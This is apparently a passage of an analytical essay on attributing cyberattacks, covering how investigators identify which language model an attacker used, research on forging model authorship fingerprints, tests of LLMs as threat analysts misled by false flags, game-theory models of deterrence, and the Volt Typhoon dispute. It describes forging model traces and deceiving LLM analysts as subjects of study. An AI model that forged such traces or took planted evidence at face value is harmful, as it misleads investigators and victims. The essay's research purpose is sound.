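Knowing for certain which model was used in an attack doesn't establish who was using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group uses a certain model in 80% of its attacks and that 40% of comparable attackers use it too. The likelihood ratio is 2, so an investigator who initially saw a 20% chance that the group was responsible would raise the estimate to only 33%. If just 2% of other attackers used the model, the ratio would be 40 and the probability 91%. A popular model is therefore weak evidence of who was responsible, as is a popular hacking tool such as Mimikatz. A harness that a group had built for itself would be better evidence, but Pasquini's test covered only widely available harnesses.

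Identifying the model is most useful when a company runs it for its customers, because investigators then know whom to ask for account records. There may be no such records for an open-weight model. Investigators can still find evidence if the attacker rents computers to run one, but the model's name won't identify the rental company.

Traces of a model can also be forged. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers attributed rewritten summaries to the model being imitated 60.8% of the time, compared with about 86% accuracy on unaltered text. If forgers could do as well with the text left behind in an attack, a match to a model would be only about 1.4 times as likely when that model wrote the text as when its style was forged. The ratio may not hold for an agent's requests and commands, which differ from summaries,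 but it is a reason not to treat a match as proof.

### A theoretical limit

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) that in most circumstances no method is guaranteed to identify the model that produced a set of texts. They adapt E. M. Gold's 1967 framework for studying when a learner can work out a language from examples.

In this framework, each model corresponds to the set of all texts it could produce. An investigator receives an endless series of texts from one unknown model, and every text that the model could produce appears in the series sooner or later. After each text, she names a suspect. She succeeds if she eventually settles on the right model and never changes her mind. A class of models counts as identifiable only if some method succeeds for every model in it, whatever order the texts arrive in. The answer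 depends on how many candidates there are and how they differ:

| Candidate models | How they differ | Is success guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number | In which texts they can produce | No |
| Unlimited number | In how likely they are to produce each text | No |
| Fixed list | In which texts they can produce | Yes |
| Fixed list | In how likely they are to produce each text | Not always |

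When the number of candidate models is unlimited, investigators may be unable to tell which one produced a text. Suppose one model can write any number of x's in a row, and for every number there is another model that can write at most that many. If the longest text so far has 100 x's, it may have come from the unlimited model or from the one that stops at 100. A text with 200 x's would leave the same doubt, because another model stops at 200. Cebrian and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, creates a similarly open-ended family of models.

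With a fixed list of models, the investigator can succeed if each model has a different set of possible texts. If one model can produce everything another can and more, some texts could only have come from the more capable one. When that model is the source, such a text will eventually appear and rule out the other.

Real language models rarely differ in this way, because almost any of them can produce almost any text. They differ in how often they produce each text. The researchers proved that even two such models can be impossible to tell apart within Gold's framework, which allows an opponent to arrange the texts in any order. The opponent can present the same series for both models, so how often a text appears doesn't help distinguish them.

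Their own example shows how much depends on this assumption. Both models write rows of x's of every length, but by the formulas in the proof, one writes an even number of x's half the time and the other a sixth of the time. If an investigator received 20 ordinary outputs and ten had an even number of x's, that result would be about 360 times as probable if they came from the first model as from the second, which would be strong but not conclusive evidence. Cebrian's team acknowledge that ordinary samples could reveal the difference over time.

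They nevertheless describe their setting as the most favourable one for defenders, because it supplies unlimited data. That helps, but an opponent who controls the order of the data takes away the information that classifiers mostly use. A real attacker has some of that control because he decides what to leave behind, and a single ransom note may reveal little. An agent that sends hundreds of requests to a decoy leaves something much closer to an ordinary sample. The proof rules out a worst-case guarantee, but a classifier could still be right 90% of the time.

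The researchers also estimated the number of candidates from public records of 359 language models and 112 datasets. They put it at more than 30,000 possible variants by 2025, doubling about every six months. They counted every pairing of an open model with a dataset, so many of these variants may never have existed.

Their estimates of the computing power needed are less discouraging for investigators than their conclusion that exhaustive search is hopeless. They estimated that Frontier, an American supercomputer, could check a text of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) against every known model in about 1.3 seconds under ideal conditions. Checking everything Americans generate in a year would take about 200 years, but investigating one attack does not require that. Getting access to the models would be harder, since many companies do not release theirs, and the estimate does not include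 privately fine-tuned versions.

Cebrian's team conclude that developers should build in traceability beforehand, for example through usage logs or watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output). They concede that attackers may remove or fake watermarks and that some developers will not add them.

### Language models as analysts

Defenders also use language models to read threat reports and suggest who carried out an attack. A model that took false clues at face value would help the attackers who planted them.

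Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025), in *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*, gave GPT-4 the public reports behind ATT&CK's group profiles and asked it to list each group's techniques. On average, only 39% of the techniques on either GPT-4's list or ATT&CK's were on both. Fewer than 1% of GPT-4's entries did not exist in ATT&CK's catalogue, but it added many techniques that ATT&CK's analysts had not recorded for the group. The researchers had told GPT-4 which group each report described, so some of the techniques it listed may have come from its training data rather than the reports.

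For attribution, the researchers built a separate system that matched passages in reports to ATT&CK's descriptions of techniques. It learned how often each technique came up in reports about each of 29 groups, then ranked the groups as suspects for reports that were not in its training data. The correct group ranked between 10th and 11th on average, compared with 15th for a random ranking. Accounting for how often each group appeared in the training reports improved the average to 7.75, and refining the matching improved it to 7.55.

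Much of the improvement over chance therefore came from knowing which groups companies write about most. Relying on this is reasonable as a starting estimate, but it biases the system towards famous groups, whoever carried out the attack. The system did worst on Lazarus and on menuPass, another name for the Chinese group APT10. Both share a wide range of techniques with other groups, which was also the problem with the Lazarus imitation in *Synthetic APTs*. Guru and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models were not good enough to automate such high-stakes decisions. They did not test how the system handled planted evidence.

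Another study used a real false-flag attack. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers struck Ukrainian government bodies with destructive malware called WhisperGate. They also defaced government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish that made the attackers look like Polish hackers. Security companies suspected Russian military intelligence but disagreed about which unit was responsible, with ESET leaning towards Sandworm. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged five officers of a different unit, 29155, which researchers call Ember Bear.

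In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) gave ChatGPT (GPT-4o) a list of WhisperGate's indicators and techniques without naming any group. It chose Sandworm, at 80% likelihood, and left Ember Bear out of its five suspects. After the researchers gave it intelligence reports about Ember Bear, it chose that group, at 85% likelihood. They also trained eight conventional classifiers on ten groups, most of them linked to Russia. Five classifiers favoured Sandworm and three favoured Ember Bear, and several of the wrong answers had more than 89% confidence.

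The researchers concluded that AI with suitable preparation can solve the attribution problem, but their evidence does not support that. ChatGPT's new answer began by treating the data as connected with Ember Bear, so it had in effect been given the answer. A report that pointed to the wrong group might have swayed it just as easily. The five percentages in its first answer added up to 330%, so they were not proper probabilities. It also treated Sandworm and APT28 as one group, although they are separate units. The list included the name WhisperGate, so the model could have recalled published opinions about the attack. Because the list consisted of indicators and techniques, the test probably did not show whether ChatGPT would have seen through the Polish disguise.

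*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on about 30 tasks, including false-flag detection. It scored this task with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. GPT-5 did best with 0.679, and another general-purpose model reached 0.672. Twelve others scored between 0.43 and 0.58, and a model specialised in cybersecurity scored lowest, at 0.286. When the task was to link an attack to a known group, GPT-5 was right 89% of the time.

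The two scores measure different things, so they do not show exactly how much harder false flags are. An F1 score also depends on how common false flags were in the test. If half the cases were false flags, a program that always answered "false flag" would score 0.67, almost as much as GPT-5. If a tenth of them were, it would score 0.18, and GPT-5's result would look much better.

Meng and colleagues also examined the causes of models' errors across all their tasks. Some models treated common tools as the mark of a particular group or linked incidents because they shared indicators, which is the mistake a false flag tries to provoke. One AI agent blamed the wrong malware family for suspicious traffic because its indicators looked similar. However, indicators that attackers had deliberately reused caused few of the failures, and contradictory reports about the same attack caused many more.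 An analyst who relies on a model therefore also has to worry about honest disagreement between security companies, such as the one over Static Tundra and Sandworm in Poland.

All these models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. The design of the tests may matter as much as the models. Guru's and Adamov's systems mainly compared written descriptions of an attack with the known habits of groups, and false flags exploit that kind of matching. Kaspersky's researchers instead exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery by checking whether the planted header fitted the rest of the program. An AI agent that can reverse-engineer malware could make the same kind of check on far more clues than a human analyst has time for. A fair test would need forgeries that nobody has written about, because current models were probably trained on accounts of how the Olympic Destroyer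 forgery was exposed.

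## What doubtful attribution does to deterrence

Governments name attackers partly to discourage the next attack. Better defences can also discourage attacks, whoever the attacker is, and strategists call this deterrence by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards, and a victim can carry out that threat only if it knows whom to punish. Attackers can take this into account before they attack. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) describes a fictional scenario in which state A considers a cyberattack on state B's power grids and ports, and first examines how well B could detect and attribute it.

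### How sure each side needs to be

Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and punishment would cost it 30. If p is the chance that the victim correctly blames and punishes it, the attacker's average result is

10 − 30p

This is negative only when p is above one third, so a victim that punishes half of the attackers it identifies would have to identify more than two thirds of all its attackers.

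The victim also has to decide how sure it needs to be. Suppose it gains 1 by punishing the guilty party and loses 4 by punishing an innocent one, perhaps because it starts a needless conflict. If c is its confidence in the suspect's guilt, its average result from punishing is

c − 4(1 − c)

This is positive only when c is above 80%. In the example of group A's indicator, the victim was 94% sure of A's guilt when other attackers rarely showed it, and 43% sure after they began to copy it. The victim should therefore punish A only in the first case.

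A's own attacks carry the indicator 60% of the time both before and after the copying starts. Before it starts, A faces a 60% chance of punishment, well above one third, so the threat works. Afterwards, A faces no chance of punishment on this evidence, although its behaviour has not changed. Confidence drops below 80% once about 4% of other groups' attacks carry the indicator. A little forgery can therefore free the imitated group from the threat of punishment, even if the victim never punishes the wrong party.

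### The blame game

To deter an attacker, punishment also has to hurt it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a game in which player A decides whether to attack player B, and B then decides whether to blame A. B may not know whether A is vulnerable to blame. If A is vulnerable, blame harms A and benefits B. If A is not vulnerable, it loses nothing, and B is harmed by making the accusation, such as by looking weak. When North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures, for example, the United States had no comparable target to attack in return.

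B may or may not know whether A is vulnerable, and A does not know how much B knows. Silence costs B something too, and it costs a well-informed B more, because the public asks why it does nothing. A B that lacks this knowledge should blame A if it thinks the chance that A is vulnerable is above

(C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here C is the cost of blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable, n is the cost of silence, and g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable one. With C = 4, g = 1 and n = 0, the threshold is 80%, as in the example above. If n rises to 2, the threshold falls to 40%. If the same calculation applies to doubts about who carried out the attack, a government under that much public pressure would punish group A at 43% confidence, even though A is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

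A vulnerable attacker facing a hesitant victim attacks if it thinks the chance that the victim is well informed is below its gain divided by its loss. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, this threshold is again one third. An attacker that is not vulnerable attacks no matter how much the victim knows.

Edwards and colleagues concluded that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attributing attacks, and that the only effective deterrent is to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss. In their game-theory model, neither better attribution nor a smaller gain deters an attacker that blame cannot hurt. But their conclusion about attribution goes too far for attackers that blame can hurt. If such an attacker has more to lose than to gain, it will hold back once it believes the victim can probably identify it. Edwards and colleagues also found that peace could become more stable if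 both sides got better at attribution. A state that is much worse at attribution than its rival is likely to become a victim, so it may decide to attack first.

The game helps explain why victims sometimes stay silent even when they know who attacked them. Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility Syria was building, because it could not punish Israel and an empty accusation would have damaged its prestige. The United States blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, as public pressure grew, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work. Edwards and colleagues chose values to fit these cases after they had happened, so the cases illustrate the game but do not test it.

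The paper's game leaves out what the paper calls false flag incidents, in which B blames A while knowing that A is innocent. It does include cases in which B mistakenly blames A for a third party's attack, which is the error most false-flag attacks aim to cause. If that blame gives A enough reason to attack B, the third party can end a peace that both A and B preferred.

### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

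The blame game has only one suspect, but *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender facing several. At most one suspect at a time gets a chance to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence, including the targets, servers and code, and decides whom to punish, if anyone.

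A defender may miss an attack, see one that did not happen, or receive evidence that points to the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, American investigators blamed Iraq when intrusions into military networks came through Abu Dhabi. The United States sent a strike team there before learning that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, but not how eager the defender is to retaliate. The defender does not know how much each attacker stands to gain. If punishing the wrong party does four times as much harm as punishing the right one does good, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 80% confident, as in the simple example. An attacker compares its gain with how much attacking would increase its chance of punishment. If the attacker in the simple example had a 10% chance of being punished for a false alarm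 without attacking, it would hold back only if attacking raised its chance of punishment above 43%.

A defender's confidence in an attribution depends on the evidence and on how often each suspect attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clue appears in 90% of state Y's attacks and 15% of state X's. If each attacks 100 times, Y is responsible for 90 of the 105 attacks with the clue, or 86%, and the defender is confident enough to punish Y. If X doubles its attacks, Y is responsible for 90 of 120, or 75%, and the defender holds back. X's aggression has made it safe for Y to attack, although the two have no agreement and Y's methods have not changed.

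This is why one state's aggression can encourage others. The effect is limited because suspicion is relative. If every suspect doubled its attacks, none would look less guilty than before. Baliga and colleagues proved that their model always has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own.

The result is an argument against dealing with adversaries one by one. The American defence strategy of 2018 concentrated on China and Russia. In the model, ignoring smaller attackers encourages them to attack, which makes China and Russia less suspect, so they can attack more freely too.

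### How better detection can backfire

Baliga and colleagues use an example to show that finding a perfect clue can leave a defender worse off. In it, North Korea would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from punishment, as in the calculation above. The United States punishes only if a real attack is at least as likely as a false alarm. Its evidence is traffic that seems to come from North Korean servers, which it sees in three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases where nobody attacked.

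In equilibrium, North Korea attacks in a quarter of its opportunities, or 100 out of 400. The United States sees the traffic in 75 of those 100 cases, and also in 75 of the 300 cases where North Korea doesn't attack. When the United States sees the traffic, there is therefore a 50% chance that North Korea attacked.

American investigators then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. If North Korea still attacked 100 times, they would find the snippet in 25 cases and the traffic alone in 50. With 75 false alarms, traffic alone would now mean a real attack only 40% of the time, so the United States would stop punishing North Korea when it found only traffic. North Korea would then expect punishment for only a quarter of its attacks, and deterring it takes at least a third. It therefore attacks more often, until it attacks at a third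 of its opportunities and traffic alone again means a real attack half the time.

The example depends on frequent false alarms. If the traffic appeared only when there was an attack, the United States could punish every attack it saw, and the snippet would make no difference. A government whose computers have been wiped knows that an attack took place, so this result matters more for ambiguous events, such as suspected probing of a network.

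Another example in the paper is closer to a false flag. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and it punishes a suspect when it is more than 75% confident of the suspect's guilt. It misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the others look Israeli. Of the Saudi attacks, it misses a third, a third look Israeli, and a third look Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes half. An attack that looks Israeli is then Israeli 76% of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi, so Iran punishes the apparent attacker in both cases.

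Iran now learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is then correct only 38% of the time, so Iran ignores it and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so evidence against Israel is correct only 62% of the time. Iran ignores that too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

In this model, reducing false alarms always helps the defender, as does detecting more attacks whose attackers it can identify. The defender also benefits from missing an attack that it would have detected but could not have attributed confidently enough to punish. An attack that looks like someone else's work can therefore do more harm to deterrence than one that nobody notices.

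### Whom to imitate and how to respond

Baliga and colleagues also model an attacker that can imitate the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate those that attack more often and those that are easier to detect, identify or copy. The defender more readily believes evidence against such a group, so imitating it draws more suspicion away from the real attacker. Lazarus was such a group in 2018, after the Sony attack. Baliga and colleagues also cite Turla's use of Iranian tools. Disguise was probably not Turla's main purpose, but the operation could still benefit from Iran's reputation.

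A reputation for hacking can also protect its owner. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, a spying operation against governments and companies around the world, to China, but they could not rule out that another state had run it from Chinese computers to mislead them. China's record makes it a natural suspect, so others are tempted to frame it, which lets Chinese hackers plausibly deny their own attacks.

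If language models make imitation easier, the groups with the most detailed public profiles are likely to become the easiest to copy. These are often the active, recognisable groups that an imitator would choose anyway. However, the imitations in the *Synthetic APTs* experiment were too generic to draw much suspicion to a particular group.

In the model, a defender can reduce some of these problems by committing in advance to punish more often than it would choose to after an attack. It should not be harsher in every case, however, and may need to punish less often when the evidence is ambiguous. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, gives similar advice, recommending that the United States respond forcefully when the information is good and accept that it cannot deter every attack.

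They also found that adding a harsher form of retaliation always improves deterrence in the model, while adding a milder one can weaken it. A victim that is unsure who attacked it will be tempted by the milder response. If the attacker loses only 6 from that response, it cannot deter an attack worth 10, even if punishment is certain. This is a problem for Hurel and Mott, who recommend swifter and proportionate action against intrusions that fall short of an armed attack in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*. Their approach could still work against small intrusions, where the attacker may gain less than 6.

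### Does attribution limit deterrence?

Both models reduce attribution to a few probabilities. Some scholars think this makes the problem look worse than it is, because governments draw on much more than the code and servers attackers leave behind. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* lists human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics alongside technical forensics. It adds that attackers cannot be confident of staying hidden, which matters because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. In Baliga's model, the signal can include all these sources, but the attacker knows how reliable they are, while a real attacker may have to guess.

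Lindsay concludes in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), as Edwards and colleagues summarise it, that deterrence is effective for high-value targets, while denial and defence are a wiser investment for lower-value ones. This is plausible. If an attack on a power grid would gain the attacker 10 but bring a punishment that meant a loss of 300, a one in 30 chance of being caught is enough to deter it. But a severe punishment is also likely to make mistakes more harmful. If punishing the wrong state does 19 times as much harm as punishing the right one does good, the victim needs 95% confidence. A victim may reach that confidence after a serious attack, because it has reason to spend more on the investigation.

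The attacker's aims can also narrow the list of suspects. An attacker who wants to force a concession has to make a demand, and the demand reveals interests that the victim can threaten. This does not help with espionage, which works best if the victim never notices it, or with an attack like Olympic Destroyer, whose makers demanded nothing.

The public cases give this side of the argument some support, because forged or ambiguous code did not prevent a judgement about which state was responsible. Anonymous American officials were blaming Russian military intelligence within weeks of the Olympic attack, despite the forged header. In Poland, investigators disagreed about which Russian group had attacked the energy sites but agreed that it was Russian. However, a list of such cases leaves out operations that investigators never attributed, so it makes attribution look more reliable than it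 is.

For other attacks, doubt does seem to have prevented retaliation. In the early 2000s, hackers in a campaign known as Titan Rain stole helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from American military networks. Investigators traced the campaign to internet addresses in China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, an account of Baliga's research, attributes the lack of retaliation to the difficulty of establishing who was responsible.

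Three more recent works on China assume that victims often know whom to blame, and examine why blame still does so little to deter attacks. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026), argue that the United States lacks a credible deterrent and should penalise Chinese operations. Herpig (2026), in *Not Out of Control*, concludes that Beijing tolerates reckless campaigns as a consequence of operating on a large scale, and that it will probably stop only when tolerating them does it more harm than ending them would. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) argues more broadly that defence is not enough without real consequences for attackers.

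A case from August 2026 illustrates their point. The US Justice Department seized the internet domains of a scanning platform and a relay service that Chinese contractors had built. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the contractors had been active since May 2018 and worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Investigators had identified the company and its clients, but the response Lee describes took away only tools that such a company could rebuild, so the attacker was barely vulnerable in the terms of the blame game.

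The lack of a painful response therefore seems to weaken deterrence of rivals as powerful as China more than doubt about who carried out an attack does. That doubt matters more for a state without wide-ranging intelligence services, because such a state may have to rely on what security companies find in the code. It also matters more when a government has to respond within days, before slower sources have produced anything, or when several hostile states have a motive.

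### What AI changes in the sums

Besides changing the chance of blame, AI can raise an attacker's gain and reduce its loss if it is punished, which would weaken deterrence even if nobody forged evidence. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that AI agents will intensify competition between states by reducing the labour cost of attacks, which increases the net gain. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, argues that AI lets a group produce more families of malware, so it loses less when one is publicly exposed. For example, if the gain rises from 10 to 15 and the loss falls from 30 to 20, an attacker must expect at least a three-quarters chance of punishment to be deterred, up from one third.

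Writers disagree more about how likely attackers are to be blamed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI undermines three kinds of evidence. Forensic analysts learn less from new exploits, agents can work around the clock without revealing their operators' habits, and geopolitical reasoning becomes less useful when non-state attackers can do what only states could do before. The last point is the most serious challenge to the view that political context makes forged code unimportant, because context helps most when few suspects are capable of the attack. The point about habits is weaker, because investigators can still use decoys and AI providers' records even if agents hide their operators' working hours.

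Balassone and colleagues go further and warn that false flags could become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access". Their experiment supports the more modest fear that if many attackers use the same agents and leave the same traces, defenders will detect more attacks that fit several suspects about equally well. In Baliga's model, evidence too weak to justify punishing anyone can be worse for deterrence than no evidence.

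In 2026, Anthropic, Google and several security companies still linked attackers who used AI to particular groups, and in some cases to individuals. These attributions do not support the section heading "Confident attribution becomes impossible" in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open whether AI will make attribution easier or harder. AI could help analysts by processing large amounts of complex information, or hinder them if many attackers use similar tools or an agent imitates another group's style. The paper also suggests that a defender who captured an attacking agent could study how it responds to defences and threats, although the attacker might later change its instructions.

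A sceptical article in Lawfare argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers, because models are good at detection and poor at deception. The long, largely autonomous intrusions of 2025 and 2026 weaken this as a general claim about attacks. The claim fits the experiments on imitation better, although most of them used models that are now out of date. Governments are also poorly placed to measure how AI is changing attacks. The American think tank CNAS (2026) noted in February that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had used new AI capabilities.

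Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, thinks the main problem is who supplies the models. He argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind it do not report criminal use of their products as Anthropic and OpenAI do. He is right about evidence from AI providers, which was central to Anthropic's disclosures, but that evidence is also missing when attackers run any open-weight model themselves, whichever country it comes from. Other evidence can make up for this, as one of Lee's own examples shows. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open models. It identified both the groups and one of the models, and Lee mentions no report from DeepSeek that helped it do so.

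His other example is harder to settle. In early July 2026, attackers used up to eight AI agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company Dream, which reported the intrusion, could not determine which model the attackers used. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Dream's researchers thought the attackers were probably connected to China because they communicated internally in simplified Chinese. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming its source.

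The language might be a very weak clue, as with VoidLink's Chinese documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwanese officials were already 90% sure of Chinese involvement because of the target. A worthless clue would leave them at 90%, still above the 80% threshold, so they could justify blaming China without the language evidence, as those who stress political context would expect. But other attackers can make the same calculation, and the more Taiwan already suspects China, the safer it is for them to attack Taiwan.

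## Accountability when the accused can say the evidence was forged

Governments accused of a cyberattack usually deny it, and they can argue that the evidence was forged. In 2024 a Chinese state agency claimed that American intelligence had fabricated Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies had linked to China. It cited leaked American software, completed by 2015, that could process text in Chinese and other languages. The agency's argument did not depend on language models, but language models will make such arguments more plausible, even when the evidence is genuine.

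### The case against China

In CISA's *U.S. and International Partners Release Advisory Warning of PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of breaking into critical infrastructure. Their May 2023 technical advisory, CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, describes intruders who relied heavily on administrative tools already installed on victims' computers and relayed their traffic through hijacked home and small-office devices near each victim. The agencies listed clues to help defenders find the group but gave no reasons for blaming China. They also warned that a system administrator's ordinary work can produce many of the same clues.

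Microsoft published its own report on the same day. The company concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, as Bamber and Shelley (2026) recount in *Major Cyber Incident*. The medium confidence applied to the group's purpose, not to its link with China.

For years officials called the group highly sophisticated but published little to support the description, according to Zetter's *Silent Train* (2026). In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the American telecoms company Lumen, described how the group reached its targets. It connected hijacked devices into a chain, used the chain to enter one network, and then discarded it. The intruders often left within hours or minutes and erased their traces. The researchers had notified hundreds of victims over three years, including defence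 contractors, satellite operators and universities with military ties. Many were in Hawaii, California and Texas, where the United States has bases and networks that support its forces in the Indo-Pacific.

These findings strengthen the case against China, because the choice of victims is hard to fake and these victims would matter in a war over Taiwan. But the findings only show what the intruders did, so readers must infer whom they worked for. Since the intruders erased their traces, outsiders can check little of the evidence.

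The most direct evidence is a second-hand account of a December 2024 meeting in Geneva. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) quotes the account from the Wall Street Journal. Wang Lei, a cyber official in China's foreign ministry, indicated that the hacking resulted from American military support for Taiwan. The Americans took this as a tacit admission, although no Chinese official directly accepted responsibility. The public knows about the remark only through American officials, who were the accusers. According to a headline that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025), the Chinese ministry called the newspaper's report a "distortion of facts".

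### China's explanations

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published three reports on Volt Typhoon in 2024. After the first, in April, a foreign ministry spokesman said Volt Typhoon was Dark Power, a known ransomware gang with no state behind it, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. By October, in *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), CVERC was calling it a false flag operation by American intelligence. The foreign ministry gave both explanations in a single answer to a journalist that month.

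The two explanations are hard to combine. If Dark Power carried out the attacks, American agencies could have falsely blamed China without forging any Chinese traces. If American agencies carried them out, it is unclear how the link to Dark Power fits in. CVERC suggested that American hackers can imitate criminal gangs, but investigators who believed such an imitation would blame criminals, not China.

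The link to Dark Power was also weak. In July CVERC had connected a ransomware sample, which appeared in reports by the security companies Trellix and ThreatMon, to internet addresses associated with Volt Typhoon. John Fokker of Trellix said in The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research* that the agency had used his company's work "to support a false conclusion". The same article describes how CVERC misread Mandiant, another security company. Mandiant had said it had not directly observed Volt Typhoon breaking into a certain kind of network device. CVERC treated this as contradicting an American government warning that the group had exploited such devices, but Mandiant was describing only what its own staff had seen.

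ThreatMon had removed some of the indicators from its report, and CVERC, citing an anonymous source inside the company, claimed that American intelligence had forced it to. ThreatMon's chief technology officer, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, saying that later analysis had suggested the indicators might be wrong and that shared indicators do not justify firm conclusions. In October, CVERC asked why a whole page had disappeared and why the revised report did not explain the change. Those questions are reasonable, and a dated correction note would have answered them. But they do not justify CVERC's conclusion that outside pressure was the only possible explanation. Even correct addresses would have proved little, since different attackers can use the same server.

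Independent reporting also weighs against the Chinese account. Several security companies, including the Romanian company Bitdefender, have reported attacks by the group on American infrastructure. Most of the others are American, and CVERC argues that such companies serve their government's interests. That possible bias is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the reports were fabricated.

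### What the Marble leak showed

On 31 March 2017 WikiLeaks published the source code of Marble, a set of CIA programming tools. Programs contain readable text, such as file names and error messages, which analysts can search for. Marble scrambled this text when programmers built the software, and the finished program unscrambled it when it ran. Scrambling hides the text from analysts' searches but does not imitate anyone.

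The claim that Marble was also made for imitation comes from the test examples in its code, which included text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi. WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* said that this would allow a "forensic attribution double game", in which the CIA pretended that a programmer spoke Chinese and then pretended to hide it. But it added that there were other possibilities, such as hiding fake error messages. CVERC left out that qualification and called the feature "obviously intended to mislead investigators". A more ordinary explanation is that the programmers were testing whether Marble could scramble text in other alphabets, which malware aimed at foreign computers might contain. The leaked code does not show which explanation is right.

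Specialists interviewed for CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what's in its latest CIA leak* thought Marble was poorly suited to false flags. Its foreign text was close to gibberish and might fool an antivirus program but not a careful reader. Security researcher Jonathan Nichols said that enough samples would reveal the tool's regular pattern, and that hiring programmers who spoke the language would be safer. Language models now make such hiring less necessary, because they can write natural Chinese at almost no cost.

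CVERC had Marble's source code and seven years to look for the tool's pattern. It claimed "ironclad evidence" of false flags, but it published no Volt Typhoon malware that Marble had processed. It described the CIA's tools and the NSA's leaked documents and wrote that the conclusion "can be inferred" from them. SentinelOne's *China's Influence Ops* found no new evidence in CVERC's report.

Marble existed by 2015 whether or not Volt Typhoon was a fabrication, so it hardly helps to decide between the two accounts. It does matter for Chinese text in malware, which is weaker evidence of a Chinese author if an investigator believes that others plant it. Other evidence, such as records of traffic through hijacked routers, is as strong as before. Volt Typhoon also relied mainly on tools that its victims already had, which left little room for planted text.

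### When an attack counts as a state's act

To hold a state legally responsible, an accuser has to show who carried out the attack, how those people were connected to the state, and which obligation the attack broke. The main rules on that connection are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Courts and governments rely on many of the articles as statements of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

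A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when their members exceed their orders. But for a state to be responsible for the acts of private individuals, Article 8 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires that they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control.

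In 1986 the International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for deciding when a state controls an armed group. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. In a passage reproduced by IHRDA, an African human rights organisation, the judges held that even a high degree of dependence on the United States did not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. A war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test to organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its own test in a 2007 judgment.

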